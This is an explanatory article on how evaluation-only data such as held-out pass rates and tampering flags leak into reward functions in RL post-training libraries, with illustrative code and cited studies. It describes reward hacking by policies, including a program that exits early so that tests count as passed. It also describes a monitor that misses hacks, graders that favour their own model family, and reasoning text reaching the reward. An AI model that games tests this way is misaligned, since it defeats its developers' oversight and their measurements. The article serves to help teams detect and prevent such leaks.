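# Reward hacking through metadata channels: how evaluation-only information leaks into reward functions in RL post-training

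## What evaluation-only information is and why it is kept from the reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use RL in post-training, the stages that follow a much longer first stage of training on text. RL researchers call the model being trained the policy, and a program or another model scores its attempts. Each attempt comes with other data, such as reference answers, test files, labels, and statistics. The scoring program needs some of these data. The rest let people see how training is changing the model, for instance whether it has begun to cheat, or how its programs do on tests that don't count toward the score. Evaluation-only information is data that are used only to measure the policy and should not influence any update to it.

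When evaluation-only data enter the reward, the policy trains on an objective that nobody chose. The measurements also stop being independent evidence, because training itself pushes them up. This can happen easily, since evaluation data and reward data often sit in the same container, and one line of code can read the wrong entry.

### The training loop

One round of training has five steps.

1. The training software draws a task, say a request to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers.
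2. The policy attempts the task several times. Each attempt, with everything the software records about it, is a rollout.
3. A reward function turns each rollout into a number, the reward. It may be ordinary code that runs tests, or a second language model that reads the rollout and grades it.
4. The software compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average over all attempts at the same task. The difference is the advantage. Four attempts that earn 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 average 0.5, so the best has an advantage of 0.5 and the worst of −0.5.
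5. An update changes the policy's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

The loop then starts again with other tasks. In this scheme, judgements about a rollout reach the policy only through the reward, so information can shape the policy even if the policy never sees it. For example, a label in a file that the policy can never open will still affect the policy if the reward function reads the label.

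RL updates the policy using the reward value, not the intention behind it, so the policy can exploit any gap between the two. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting a misspecified objective to gain high reward without satisfying the intended goal. Suppose the reward for a coding task is the share of tests a program passes, and the test software counts a normal exit as a pass. The policy can write a correct median function or a single line that exits before any test runs. Both earn full reward, but the second is much easier to find by chance.

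### One record and its three readers

The median task will serve as the running example. Its record has six fields.

The *prompt* states the task and comes with five *visible tests*, which the policy can use to check its work. The policy cannot see the ten *hidden tests*, and the reward is the share of them that its program passes. Another twenty tests do not count towards the reward, and the share of them that the program passes is the *held-out pass rate*. A *behaviour flag* is 1 if a monitoring program judges that the rollout tampered with the tests (as in the early exit above) and 0 otherwise. The *difficulty estimate* is the share of attempts at this task that an earlier model failed, and the team uses it only to report results separately for easy and hard tasks.

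The table gives the permissions. The evaluator is whoever measures the policy, a person or a program.

| Field | Policy may read | Reward function may read | Evaluator may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Visible tests | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden tests | no | yes | yes |
| Held-out pass rate | no | no | yes |
| Behaviour flag | no | no | yes |
| Difficulty estimate | no | no | yes |

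Most confusion on this subject comes from treating "hidden from the policy" and "held out from training" as the same thing. The policy never reads the ten hidden tests, but they are not held out, because their results are the reward and the policy learns from them at every update. If none of the ten tries an empty list, a policy that ignores empty lists loses no reward, and over many rounds its programs may come to fit those ten tests rather than the task. The twenty held-out tests exist to catch that. A program that passes nine of the ten hidden tests but only twelve of the twenty held-out ones (0.9 against 0.6) is a warning sign, provided the held-out score has not influenced training.

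A field is evaluation-only because of how a team decides to use it, not because of what it contains. If the team starts choosing training tasks by their difficulty estimates, those estimates become a training input. This may be sensible, but the estimates are no longer evaluation-only, even if they are still documented that way.

### What counts as a leak

Write the reward as R(y, s, e). Here y is the rollout itself, that is, the task and what the policy wrote and did; s stands for the scoring fields, which the designers intend the reward function to read; and e stands for the evaluation-only fields. There is a leak if, for some y and s, two values of e give different rewards:

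R(y, s, e₁) ≠ R(y, s, e₂).

Where no such pair exists the reward has the property of noninterference: changing the protected input e never changes the output.

With the reward as designed, the program that passes nine of the ten hidden tests earns 0.9. If someone adds a term that subtracts half the behaviour flag, the same program with the same test results earns 0.9 when the flag is 0 and 0.4 when it is 1. This is a leak because the flag now changes the reward, even if penalising tampering would have been a good idea.

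Under this definition, e leaks if overwriting it, with everything else held fixed, changes the reward. In a healthy run the reward and the held-out pass rate rise together, because better programs pass more tests of every sort. This is not a leak, because replacing the recorded held-out pass rate with any other number would leave the reward unchanged. A check that looked for correlation between the two would flag every successful run.

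Three things complicate this comparison in practice. First, a leak may affect the reward only at certain values of e. If the reward function adds a bonus when the held-out pass rate exceeds 0.95, changing the rate from 0.4 to 0.6 does not change the reward, so equal rewards in one comparison do not prove that there is no leak. Second, some reward functions are random, as when a model grader gives the same rollout 7 on one reading and 8 on the next, so one has to compare the distribution of rewards under each value of e. The third and most awkward complication is relabelling. Suppose a script averages the hidden and held-out pass rates into a new field called "quality" and files it among the scoring fields. Holding s fixed then holds the leaked information fixed too, so the rewards are equal even though the held-out tests determine half the reward. To catch this, one has to trace each field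 to its origin and treat anything computed from an evaluation-only field as evaluation-only.

### Faults that resemble a leak

Evaluation tasks can end up in the training data. A policy trained on a benchmark's problems will do well on that benchmark, but its score is weak evidence of how well it handles other problems. The reward function may still work correctly, reading only the scoring fields of each task. Removing the overlapping tasks fixes this problem, but it does not stop evaluation-only information from leaking into the reward function, which can happen even when the training set shares no tasks with any benchmark.

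A policy can also get the answers itself, for example if the hidden tests are in a directory it can read. The information then travels through the rollout: the policy reads the expected outputs and writes a program that prints them. This access doesn't change the reward for any given program, so the comparison above, which keeps y fixed, will not detect the problem. Restricting the policy's file access will fix it, but will not fix a leak into the reward function, which can occur even when the policy has no access to the information.

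A scoring field can also contain mistakes. One of the ten hidden tests might expect 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, when the right answer is 2.5. Correct programs then lose a tenth of their reward, and the policy may eventually learn the error. The training is flawed, but the reward function was supposed to read this field. An independent measure can reveal this kind of mistake, because reward rises as the policy learns the wrong answer while the held-out pass rate stalls or drops. If the held-out pass rate has leaked into the reward, the evaluator can no longer rely on that contrast.

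### Why the measure stays outside

An obvious objection is that this wastes information. If a flag for cheating is any good, surely the reward should punish cheating?

Evaluation-only information is easiest to study in toy worlds where the true goal is known. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a DeepMind paper by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), presents small grids that an agent crosses one cell at a time. Each grid has two scores. The agent receives the reward R and learns from it, but never observes the performance function R*, which captures what the designers actually want. The paper classes a problem as one of robustness if R and R* are the same, and as one of specification if they differ, because the reward then leaves out something that matters.

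In one of the grids, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one per step, and a box stands on the shortest route. The performance function R* subtracts a further 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nothing can move it back. If an agent reaches the goal in six steps and leaves the box in a corner, its reward is 44 and its performance is 34. The 10-point gap shows that the agent does damage nobody told it to avoid. If a programmer adds the same penalty to the reward function R, the two scores will agree on every run. The agent may well learn to spare the box, but the scores would agree whatever it did, so their agreement is no evidence that it would avoid other damage. Leike and colleagues caution that each performance function is made for its own environment and does not necessarily carry over to other cases of the same problem.

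In the toy world, one could at least argue that training on R* gives the right behaviour. Outside it the argument is weaker because, as the same paper notes, the true performance function exists only implicitly in what the designer wants, and even the designer has no access to it. Held-out pass rates and behaviour flags approximate that function, and an approximation may be good enough for measuring but still make a poor training target. In the grid about switching an agent off, for example, R* is the reward over episodes without an interruption, and Leike and colleagues remark in a footnote that this could introduce a bias if used as an objective.

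In 2026, Çağatan and Zhao presented the grids to language models as text. In the grid where a shortcut is punished only when a supervisor is present, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, averaged 28.09 points of observed reward and 13.39 of hidden performance. They then trained four open-weight Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Observed reward rose reliably, but hidden performance did not improve and in some cases got worse. This divergence was visible only because hidden performance was not part of the reward.

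Some of the gap before training probably comes from ignorance rather than gaming, since the prompts did not state the goal. In a grid that requires laps around a track, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. A sister model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, reached 48.42 without being told. Hidden scores can also mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high score of 41.27 on the grid that tests whether an agent accepts interruption, but the transcripts show that it walked into the interruption tile because it mistook it for an object to collect. An evaluator who reads the transcripts can discount that score, but using it as a reward would have reinforced the misunderstanding.

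A team may put a cheating flag into the reward, provided it knows it has done so. The flag is then a scoring field, and the team needs another way to find out whether the policy cheats. When the flag leaks into the reward, nobody has made that decision, and the team still charts the flag as an evaluation-only measure.

### The info dictionary

The practice of carrying measurements alongside the reward predates the post-training of language models. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presented a toolkit that gave RL environments a common interface. After each action, the environment returns an observation, a reward, a marker for the end of the episode, and a dictionary named "info". The paper explains the first three but not "info". It does discuss a related problem. RL had no equivalent of the hidden test set in supervised learning, so someone had to check whether an algorithm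 had overfitted to the problems used to test it. Brockman and colleagues relied on published write-ups and source code for this.

Gym's early documentation appears to have barred agents from learning from "info" in official evaluations, though the evidence is second-hand. Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI Gym Learning*, a translated repost of what seems to be that documentation, describes the "info" dictionary as diagnostic information that is sometimes useful for learning, but says that "formal evaluations do not allow this information to be used for learning". A textbook, *The Reinforcement Learning Workshop*, likewise says that using "info" in training is not allowed for standard benchmark comparisons.

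Later documentation drops the prohibition. One edition of Gym's *API* page calls the contents of "info" "helpful for debugging, logging, and sometimes learning", and another edition omits "sometimes". Both editions mention code that modifies the reward based on data in "info" as something a user might reasonably want. In August 2026, the Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for Gym's successor Gymnasium, still listed learning among the uses. None of these pages gives a reason for the change. The old rule concerned official evaluations, and it may have lapsed without anyone deciding that the risk was gone.

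The rule was perhaps never easy to keep, because the dictionary mixes evaluation-only fields with scoring fields and doesn't label either. According to the Gymnasium page, it might contain metrics of the agent's performance, variables hidden from the agent's observations, and the separate terms that add up to the reward. For years, "info" also recorded whether an episode had ended because the task was over or because time had run out. Most RL algorithms need this distinction because they estimate future reward and have to treat the two endings differently, yet the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that a large number of implementations missed the entry. The developers eventually moved the distinction out of the dictionary and into its own return value. That fixed the opposite of a leak, since learning code had missed an entry it should have read, but both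 errors arise because the dictionary's entries are unlabeled. In Gym, the environment returned the dictionary together with a finished reward, whereas in language-model post-training a similar dictionary is often passed to the reward function as an argument.

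## How training libraries carry metadata into the reward function

In most post-training libraries, the user writes the reward function, and the library calls it with the policy's answer and metadata. Whether an evaluation-only field leaks therefore depends on what the library passes and what the user's code does with it.

The libraries also handle a field in different places depending on whether it exists before training starts. In the median task, the difficulty estimate and the twenty held-out tests do, so the dataset row carries them. The held-out pass rate and the behaviour flag exist only after the policy has made an attempt, so some code has to compute and store them. Mistakes can happen in either case.

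### Why the containers are generic

One training run often mixes several kinds of task. A mathematics problem needs a reference answer and a coding problem needs tests, so no fixed set of fields would suit every row. Verifiers, a library from the company Prime Intellect for building and scoring RL tasks, has a field called `info` for whatever else a row needs. Prime Intellect's *Reference* defines it as a dictionary with string keys and values of any type. In *Environments*, a guide to the same library, one sample row holds a task type and a difficulty of 3, while the next holds a task type and a programming language. The median task's team keeps the same sort of difficulty number only for its reports.

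The software also needs metadata to choose a scoring rule. When a user combines several verifiers environments for mixed training, the library uses `info["env_id"]` to find the right one for each row. *GRPO Trainer*, a guide in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library, does the same with a dataset column called `task`. Each reward function returns a number for its own kind of task and `None` for the others, and the trainer ignores the `None` values. Routing by name can fail when labels don't match. In the guide's example, the programming rows are labeled "code", but their reward function checks for "coding". As printed, that function returns `None` for every row, so the programming tasks earn no reward from either function.

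Logging is another reason to keep the task, the answer, the test results and the difficulty together, because someone investigating a sudden jump in reward wants to see them side by side.

These are good reasons, and a stricter container would make all of this harder. But the guides to TRL, verl and verifiers describe no way to mark a dataset field as readable only by the evaluator. A library also couldn't determine automatically which fields are evaluation-only, because a team decides that.

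### TRL and ms-swift

TRL's trainer implements group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which computes advantages by comparing several attempts at the same task. According to TRL's guide from when 1.6.0 was the latest stable version, a reward function must accept the prompts, the policy's answers as text and as tokens, the trainer's state, two logging functions, and every dataset column other than the prompt. Hugging Face suggests that the easiest way to comply is to include `**kwargs`, a Python parameter that collects every argument the function does not name.

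For the median task, every reward function receives the hidden tests, the held-out tests and the difficulty estimate, whether it needs them or not. A user could easily miss this because the guide's entry for the training dataset describes additional columns as ignored. Presumably this means the columns are left out of the model's input, since the entry for reward functions lists them among the arguments.

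Values produced during the attempt can also reach the reward functions through an environment, a user-supplied object that the policy acts on through tools. The environment's `reset` method receives the fields of the dataset row, and after the attempt the reward functions receive the environment itself, including everything it has stored. If the environment runs the held-out tests and stores the result, a reward function can read that result.

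TRL's logging function, `log_metric`, plots a number without adding it to the reward, so the team could use it to track the held-out pass rate. But the trainer passes `log_metric` to the reward function, so the team would compute the measurement and the reward in the same function body. One wrong variable name in the return line would then leak the held-out pass rate into the reward.

The training library ms-swift, from ModelScope, works in much the same way. According to ms-swift's *Reward Function*, a function can read the other dataset columns as named parameters or with `kwargs.get`. If a column is missing or has been renamed, a named parameter without a default value stops the program with an error, whereas `kwargs.get` returns `None` and the function continues. The library also discards the original assistant response in a dataset row, and its guide advises users who want to keep the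 response to store it in an extra column. The reward function then receives the old answer too, even if the user kept it only to compare with new answers later.

### verl

The library verl, whose source code carries ByteDance's copyright, keeps its metadata in a dictionary called `extra_info`. A reward manager is the component that calls the user's scoring function, and the simplest one in verl works as follows.

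1. If the batch already contains scores from a reward model, the manager returns those, and the scoring function never runs.
2. Otherwise it fetches the reference answer, the name of the data source and `extra_info` for each rollout.
3. It writes two more values into `extra_info`: the number of turns in the rollout, and any reward scores that the rollout has brought with it.
4. It calls the scoring function with the data source, the policy's answer, the reference answer and `extra_info`.
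5. If the function returns a single number, that number is the reward. If it returns a dictionary, the entry named `score` is the reward, and the manager stores every entry for logging.

The returned dictionary is a convenient place to record other measurements alongside the score. If the scoring function for the median task returns a `score` of 0.9 and a `held_out` of 0.6, the policy trains on 0.9 and the log shows both.

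The incoming dictionary differs from the one in the dataset because the manager adds two values before passing it to the scoring function. Someone who inspects the dataset before training will see neither. If the dataset already has an entry called `num_turns`, perhaps the number of turns an earlier model needed, the manager overwrites it. If a team tracks the number of turns only to see whether training makes the policy long-winded, its reward function can still read that evaluation-only value.

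*Reward Loop*, a page of verl's documentation by Ding, last updated in February 2026, describes the library's current default system, which spreads scoring across machines. The system's scoring functions take the same four inputs. Users can also write their own reward manager, which receives the complete data item, so removing a field from `extra_info` does not hide it from the manager if it is elsewhere in the item. In Ding's example of a model grader, the code fills part of the grader's prompt from `extra_info`, so metadata can also affect the reward through that prompt.

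### verifiers, old and new

The older interface of verifiers, v0, shows most plainly how a measurement can reach the reward, although Prime Intellect has deprecated it and plans to remove it. In v0, a reward function's parameter names determine what it receives. A parameter called `completion` receives the policy's output, `answer` the reference answer, `info` the metadata, and `state` the full record of the rollout.

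Access to `state` largely undoes the restriction of naming inputs in this way. A function that names only `state` can still read the metadata, because looking up `info` or `answer` in the state leads to the original row. According to Prime Intellect, the state also holds the reward, the advantage and the metrics after scoring.

All reward functions share this state object, and any of them can change it. They run in the order the user added them. Prime Intellect presents this as a convenience, since one function can store a value that a later function would otherwise have to recompute. The library then takes a weighted sum of the functions' results. A function with a weight of zero serves as a metric, so the library logs its result without adding it to the total.

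The rewritten interface, v1, appeared as a preview in version 0.2.0 of the package. The package's release page, *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026), dates that version to 10 July 2026 and version 0.4.1 to 3 November. In v1, each dataset row becomes a `TaskData` object with declared fields that later code cannot change. In the addition problems used as an example in Prime Intellect's *Tasksets*, `TaskData` has a field for the correct sum, and the reward function compares the policy's last reply with it. Immutability keeps a metric from overwriting the correct sum but does not restrict reading, so if the median task's `TaskData` includes the difficulty estimate, every reward method of that task can read it.

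Users can also add reward functions to a v1 task from a configuration file. These functions again receive inputs according to their parameter names. Prime Intellect lists only three names, `task`, `trace` and `runtime`, but each gives the function broad access. The task includes all the data in the row. The trace is the record of the rollout. The runtime is the place where the policy's program ran, often a sandbox, and code with access to it can run commands and read files, including any held-out tests left there. Naming the trace is more explicit than accepting a catch-all argument, but readers can tell little from the name about which parts of the record the function uses.

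A v1 reward function can probably read a metric that the software has already computed. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, the announcement of the new interface, calls the trace "the single source of truth for all data accumulated during a rollout", and reward functions receive that same trace. The monitoring service Latitude describes the trace as including rewards, and its software exports both rewards and metrics. Users can set a priority for each function they add, and functions with higher priorities run first. However, the taskset guide does not specify whether this order applies across metrics and rewards or only within each group, or when a metric's value is added to the trace. A developer can check a given version by printing the trace from inside a reward function.

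Even a negative answer would offer limited protection. Prime Intellect notes that `trace.task.data` is the `TaskData` object, so a function that receives only the trace can still read any held-out tests stored as task data, run them, and recompute the metric.

The table shows where a team would probably keep two of the median task's fields in each library.

| Library | Difficulty estimate | Held-out pass rate | What becomes the reward |
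|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | dataset column | `log_metric`, or a reward function with weight zero | sum of the functions' results, weighted if the user sets weights |
| verl | `extra_info` | extra entry in the returned dictionary | the entry named `score` |
| verifiers v0 | `info` | reward function with weight zero | weighted sum of the functions' results |
| verifiers v1 | field of `TaskData` | metric, or a reward function with weight zero | results of the reward functions, each with a weight |

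### Forwarding everything

These interfaces leak only when a line of code lets the evaluation-only value change the returned reward. That line may be in a helper function written for another purpose. A catch-all argument that the function never uses is harmless, and most of Hugging Face's own examples have one.

```python
# Illustrative
def reward_func(completions, **kwargs):
    return graded_pass_rate(completions, **kwargs)

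def graded_pass_rate(completions, hidden_tests, difficulty=None, **kwargs):
    rates = pass_rates(completions, hidden_tests)
    if difficulty is not None:
        rates = [r * (1 + d) for r, d in zip(rates, difficulty)]
    return rates
```

Suppose the helper comes from a reporting script that gives extra credit for hard tasks. Before the dataset has a `difficulty` column, a program that passes nine of the ten hidden tests earns a reward of 0.9. Then a colleague adds the column to report results for easy and hard tasks separately. With a difficulty estimate of 0.3, the same program earns 1.17. Nobody has edited the reward function or the helper, and a reviewer who reads only the change to the dataset has no reason to suspect that it affects training.

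Forwarding every dataset column to the reward function is risky even where it does no harm today, because any function further down the chain can start using a new column as soon as the names match.

### Writing a measurement to shared state

A zero weight keeps a function's return value out of the total but doesn't change anything else the function does, so the function can still affect the reward. The guide to v0 includes an example. One function, with weight zero, measures how similar the answer is to the reference on a scale from 0 to 1 and stores the result in the state. A second function, with weight one, reads the stored value and returns 1 if it exceeds 0.8. This design is deliberate, and nothing leaks, because the similarity comes from the reference answer, which is a scoring field. However, the same structure can also carry an evaluation-only value into the reward.

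```python
# Illustrative, in the style of verifiers v0
async def hidden_rate(completion, info, state) -> float:
    state["pass_rate"] = run_tests(completion, info["hidden_tests"])
    return state["pass_rate"]

async def held_out_rate(completion, info, state) -> float:
    state["pass_rate"] = run_tests(completion, info["held_out_tests"])
    return state["pass_rate"]

async def tests_passed(state) -> float:
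    return state["pass_rate"]

rubric = vf.Rubric(
    funcs=[hidden_rate, held_out_rate, tests_passed],
    weights=[0.0, 0.0, 1.0],
)
```

Here the team began with `hidden_rate` and `tests_passed`, and the program from the running example earned 0.9. Someone then copied `hidden_rate` to make a metric for the held-out tests and forgot to change the name it stores its result under. The new function overwrites the old value before `tests_passed` reads it, so the reward drops to 0.6 and the policy now trains on the held-out tests alone. The list of weights looks correct. If the new function had come last in the list, the reward would have stayed at 0.9.

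The order can also be less predictable. In v0, a rubric is a set of reward functions with their weights, and Prime Intellect recommends packaging metrics into separate "monitor rubrics". The library runs the rubrics in a group in parallel and adds up their rewards. If `held_out_rate` sits in a monitor rubric, the reward may depend on whether the held-out tests finish before `tests_passed` reads the state. Such a leak could affect only some rollouts, and might disappear when a developer tests a single rollout on a lightly loaded machine.

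### Colliding names and fallbacks

Code looks up values in a generic dictionary by name, so two pieces of code that use the same name for different things will interfere with each other. The most tempting names are the vaguest, such as "score", "quality" and "result".

```python
# Illustrative, in the style of verl
def compute_score(data_source, solution_str, ground_truth, extra_info):
    if "score" in extra_info:
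        return extra_info["score"]
    return run_tests(solution_str, ground_truth)
```

The first two lines save time by skipping the tests when another stage has already graded the rollout. verl's own reward manager follows a similar rule at a higher level, returning existing reward-model scores without calling the scoring function. The rule is sound as long as only one component ever writes the value, but if anyone can add keys to the dictionary, whoever uses the name next controls the reward.

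The effect depends on when the stray score appeared. If a script has recorded an earlier model's held-out pass rate in each dataset row under the name `score`, every rollout for a task earns the same reward regardless of what the policy wrote, and every advantage is zero. This fault is fairly easy to spot. TRL, for instance, logs the share of samples whose group of rollouts shows no variation in reward, and that share would jump to 100 per cent. If a monitoring component instead writes each new rollout's own held-out pass rate under that name, the rewards vary between rollouts and rise as the policy improves, so the run looks normal even though the policy is being trained on the evaluation.

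A collision can also happen on the way out.

```python
# Illustrative
return {"score": hidden_rate, **evaluation}
```

This line is meant to return a dictionary containing the reward and some measurements for the log. In Python, a later dictionary entry replaces an earlier one with the same name, so if `evaluation` contains an entry called `score`, that entry becomes the reward. Putting the reward last would fix this particular line, but the measurement called `score` would then be missing from the log.

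Names also matter in v1, even though its data is typed. Prime Intellect explains that a function added from a configuration file replaces an existing one of the same name, so that users can swap out a signal without changing the task's code. Any setting the user leaves out keeps its old value. If a user adds a held-out test as a reward function, intending to give it weight zero, but reuses the existing reward's name and omits the weight, the test replaces the original reward and inherits its weight.

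### Adding up every number

Developers sometimes keep the terms of a reward in a dictionary and sum them, so they can add a term without editing the formula.

```python
# Illustrative
reward = sum(v for v in result.values() if isinstance(v, (int, float)))
```

This works until the dictionary contains a number that is not a reward term, and scoring functions often return such numbers. One example is AgentFly, a library for training language-model agents. According to its *Predefined Rewards*, the question-answering function returns one dictionary with the reward, the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that combines precision and recall), an exact-match score, the precision and the recall. The reward has its own entry, called "reward", so the format is safe for code that reads it by name.

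Applying the summing line to that dictionary would change the objective. Suppose the reference answer has three words and the policy gives only two of them. Precision is 1, recall is 0.67, F1 is 0.8 and exact match is 0. If the reward equals the F1 score, this answer should earn 0.8, against 1 for a perfect answer. Summing the dictionary's values gives about 3.27 and 5 instead, so the partial answer earns 65 per cent of the maximum rather than 80 per cent. The policy would also be trained on exact match, even if the team had tracked it only as a measurement.

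The median task is a worse case because its fields conflict. Suppose the hidden tests accept an early exit as a pass, while the held-out tests run in a separate process, so exiting early does not pass them. The difficulty estimate is 0.3.

| | Honest program | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pass rate | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Held-out pass rate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Behaviour flag | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty estimate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
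| Sum | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The sum adds a full point when a program is caught tampering. Without the flag, the honest program would have scored higher, 1.8 to 1.3. Storing the flag as true or false instead of as a number doesn't help, because Python treats booleans as integers and the summing line would still include them.

### Promoting a zero-weight metric

In the cases so far, a value gets into the reward by accident. A zero-weight metric can also enter the reward when somebody changes its weight. The metric's function already runs on every rollout and its results are already logged, so adding it to the reward only requires changing one number.

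In verifiers v1, the change can be made without opening the task's code. The configuration file can override the settings of an existing function while keeping the function itself, and Prime Intellect's own example of this is "turning an existing zero-weight reward into a training signal". Schematically, and with key names that may differ from the library's:

```toml
# Illustrative
[env.taskset.task.rewards.held_out_rate]
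weight = 1.0
```

This is often proper. A developer may write a new reward term, run it at weight zero for a day to check that its values make sense, and then switch it on. The term was always meant for training, so it was never evaluation-only. A team might also log the length of the policy's answers, find that they keep growing, and decide to penalise length. Length then becomes a scoring field, like a cheating flag that a team knowingly puts into the reward.

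Promoting a metric into the reward is a leak when the team still treats it as evaluation-only. For example, suppose one program for the median task passes nine of the ten hidden tests and twelve of the twenty held-out ones, while another passes eight and seventeen. With the held-out metric at weight zero, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, so the first program wins. At weight one, the rewards are 1.5 and 1.65, so the second wins. The second program may well be better, which could motivate the change. But if the evaluator still charts the held-out pass rate to check for overfitting, it is charting a quantity that training now pushes up directly.

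The person reading the chart may not be the one who changed the weight, and can easily miss the change. In v1, a run's configuration can set the weight to one while the task's code still shows zero, so someone who reviews only the code will miss it. The change may also be hard to see in the log. In v0, every reward function appears in the rollout metrics whether or not it has a weight, so when a metric is promoted into the reward, its line continues on the same chart under the same name.

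In the v0 interface, a metric is a reward function with a weight of zero. In v1, a developer can instead declare a function as a metric, which Prime Intellect describes as a way to record non-scored values. The taskset guide mentions weights only for rewards, so changing a weight should not turn a declared metric into a reward. Someone would have to add a new reward function that uses the value, which takes more effort and is easier to see in the configuration. If a developer declares a held-out pass rate as a zero-weight reward, however, changing the weight is enough to add it to the training reward. Until then, the training runs and logs would be identical to those with a declared metric.

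## Model graders that are shown too much of the record

In the leaks described so far, code reads an evaluation-only value and calculates with it. When a language model does the scoring, a leak doesn't require such code. A held-out pass rate can influence the score if it appears anywhere in the text that the reward code sends to the grader.

### From record to prompt

Suppose the team behind the median task also wants to reward programs that are carefully written and easy to read. Tests cannot measure these qualities, so the team adds a model grader that returns a score from 0 to 10.

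1. The training software collects everything about a rollout in one record: the prompt, the policy's reasoning, its program, the test results, and whatever the monitoring programs have added, such as the behaviour flag.
2. A prompt builder, a short function in the reward code, converts the record into text. Programmers call this serialising, and one standard function call will do it for a whole dictionary.
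3. The builder puts the grading instructions in front of the text and sends both to the grader.
4. The grader replies, and the reward function extracts the score from the reply.

```python
# Illustrative
def build_prompt(rollout):
    return INSTRUCTIONS + json.dumps(rollout, default=str)

async def quality(rollout) -> float:
    reply = await grader(build_prompt(rollout))
    return parse_score(reply) / 10
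```

If the record holds only the task and the program, the grader gives the program from the running example an 8, for a reward of 0.8. A colleague then stores the held-out pass rate in the record so that it appears in the log. The text the grader reads now includes `"held_out_pass_rate": 0.6`. The grader infers that the program fails on many inputs and gives it a 6. With a stored value of 0.95, it might have given a 9. The program is the same each time, so the held-out pass rate is leaking into the reward.

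A search of the reward code for `held_out_pass_rate` will find nothing, because the name occurs only where the colleague's code stores the value, and that line looks like ordinary logging. The summing line in the previous section added up only numbers, but a grader can also use text, including a comment such as "probably exits early", a file name, or an error message from a monitoring program.

The effect may even look sensible. When the summing line picked up the behaviour flag, it added a point for tampering, and a team would probably notice a policy that tampered more and more. A grader that reads "tampered with tests: true" is more likely to lower the score. The team is then still training on the flag, but has no reason to investigate because tampering flags become rarer during training, as everyone hoped.

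How much a leaked field affects a grader's score depends on the field's name and the program being graded. A grader is more likely to use a value called `held_out_pass_rate` than one called `m3`, because the first name makes clear what the value measures. If a program is plainly broken, the grader will score it low whatever the pass rate. The leak may therefore change the reward for only some rollouts, and the ordinary variation in the grader's scores makes it harder to detect.

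Teams have reasons to send the grader the whole record. An agent may run dozens of commands before it answers, and a grader given only the answer cannot detect whether the agent deleted somebody's files along the way. Choosing the fields by hand takes work for every new kind of task. Builders are also more likely to notice a missing field than an extra one, because leaving out a field the grader needs makes the grades obviously poor, while everything still runs with an extra field.

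Reasoning text is especially easy to include by accident, because software often stores a model's reasoning and its answer in a single string, and the builder has to remove the reasoning. For instance, a rule that deletes everything between an opening and a closing marker may delete nothing if the policy reached its token limit before writing the closing marker.

### How far a label moves the score

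All this assumes that graders respond to labels in their prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an experiment close to the comparison that defines a leak. Anthropic often has Claude models review the transcripts of other Claude models, so it tested whether they favour Claude. Graders scored agent rollouts from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour, and some of the rollouts contained an unacceptable action, such as an agent escalating its own permissions. The prompt attributed each rollout either to Claude or to another company's frontier model. The labels carried no information, since all the rollouts came from one model that was not among the graders.

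Two of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave measurably higher scores to rollouts with the Claude label, especially when their instructions identified them as Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was below 0.2 points.

So a single piece of metadata can change a grader's score while the rollout stays the same. The small effect on the stronger models is only partly reassuring, because authorship has no bearing on whether an agent behaved safely and a good grader should ignore it, whereas a good grader has every reason to use a held-out pass rate as evidence of a program's quality. The pass rate would probably have a larger effect, which might not shrink in stronger models, though Anthropic did not test this.

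Anthropic also deliberately changes scores through the prompt. Its automated audits sometimes write the start of a response and let the model finish it, which public users of Opus 4.6 cannot do. Anthropic therefore tells the scoring model, in a note, that behaviour after such a start offers no opportunity for real-world misuse and should not count towards many of the criteria. The audit scores are measurements rather than rewards, but the note, like a leaked label, is text beside the transcript that changes how the scorer judges it.

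Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, reports a related mistake by a training monitor. Anthropic ran a key part of the monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, and it detected about 90 per cent of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It failed to flag one because an inoculation prompt described the behaviour as permissible. Such a prompt permits a bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to generalise from it to other kinds of misbehaviour.

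### Reasoning that reached the reward at Anthropic

The libraries make it possible for a behaviour flag or a held-out pass rate to reach the reward through a metadata dictionary, but there appears to be no published account of this happening by accident in a real training run. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because the leak causes no error message, companies publish few details of their training faults, and a team that never looks for the leak will have nothing to report.

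The closest documented accidents involve the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Some developers want to use this text as evidence of what a model is doing, so they try to keep it out of the reward. Training on the text makes it weaker evidence because it shapes the text towards whatever scores well.

Showing a grader the policy's reasoning differs from leaking a behaviour flag, because the evaluator adds the flag to the record but the policy writes the reasoning. In the notation R(y, s, e), the reasoning would normally be part of the rollout, y. To treat its exposure as a leak, one has to move it to e and ask whether changing the reasoning, while keeping the actions and answer the same, would change the reward. The difference also affects training, because the policy can change its reasoning directly but can change a flag only by changing the behaviour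 that the monitor judges.

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 reports that a technical error let reasoning text affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01 per cent of training episodes. All of these episodes involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number came late in training. They could matter more than their small share suggests, because a grader is more likely to react to reasoning about a dangerous request than to reasoning about a spreadsheet, and late in training fewer updates remain to reverse an effect.

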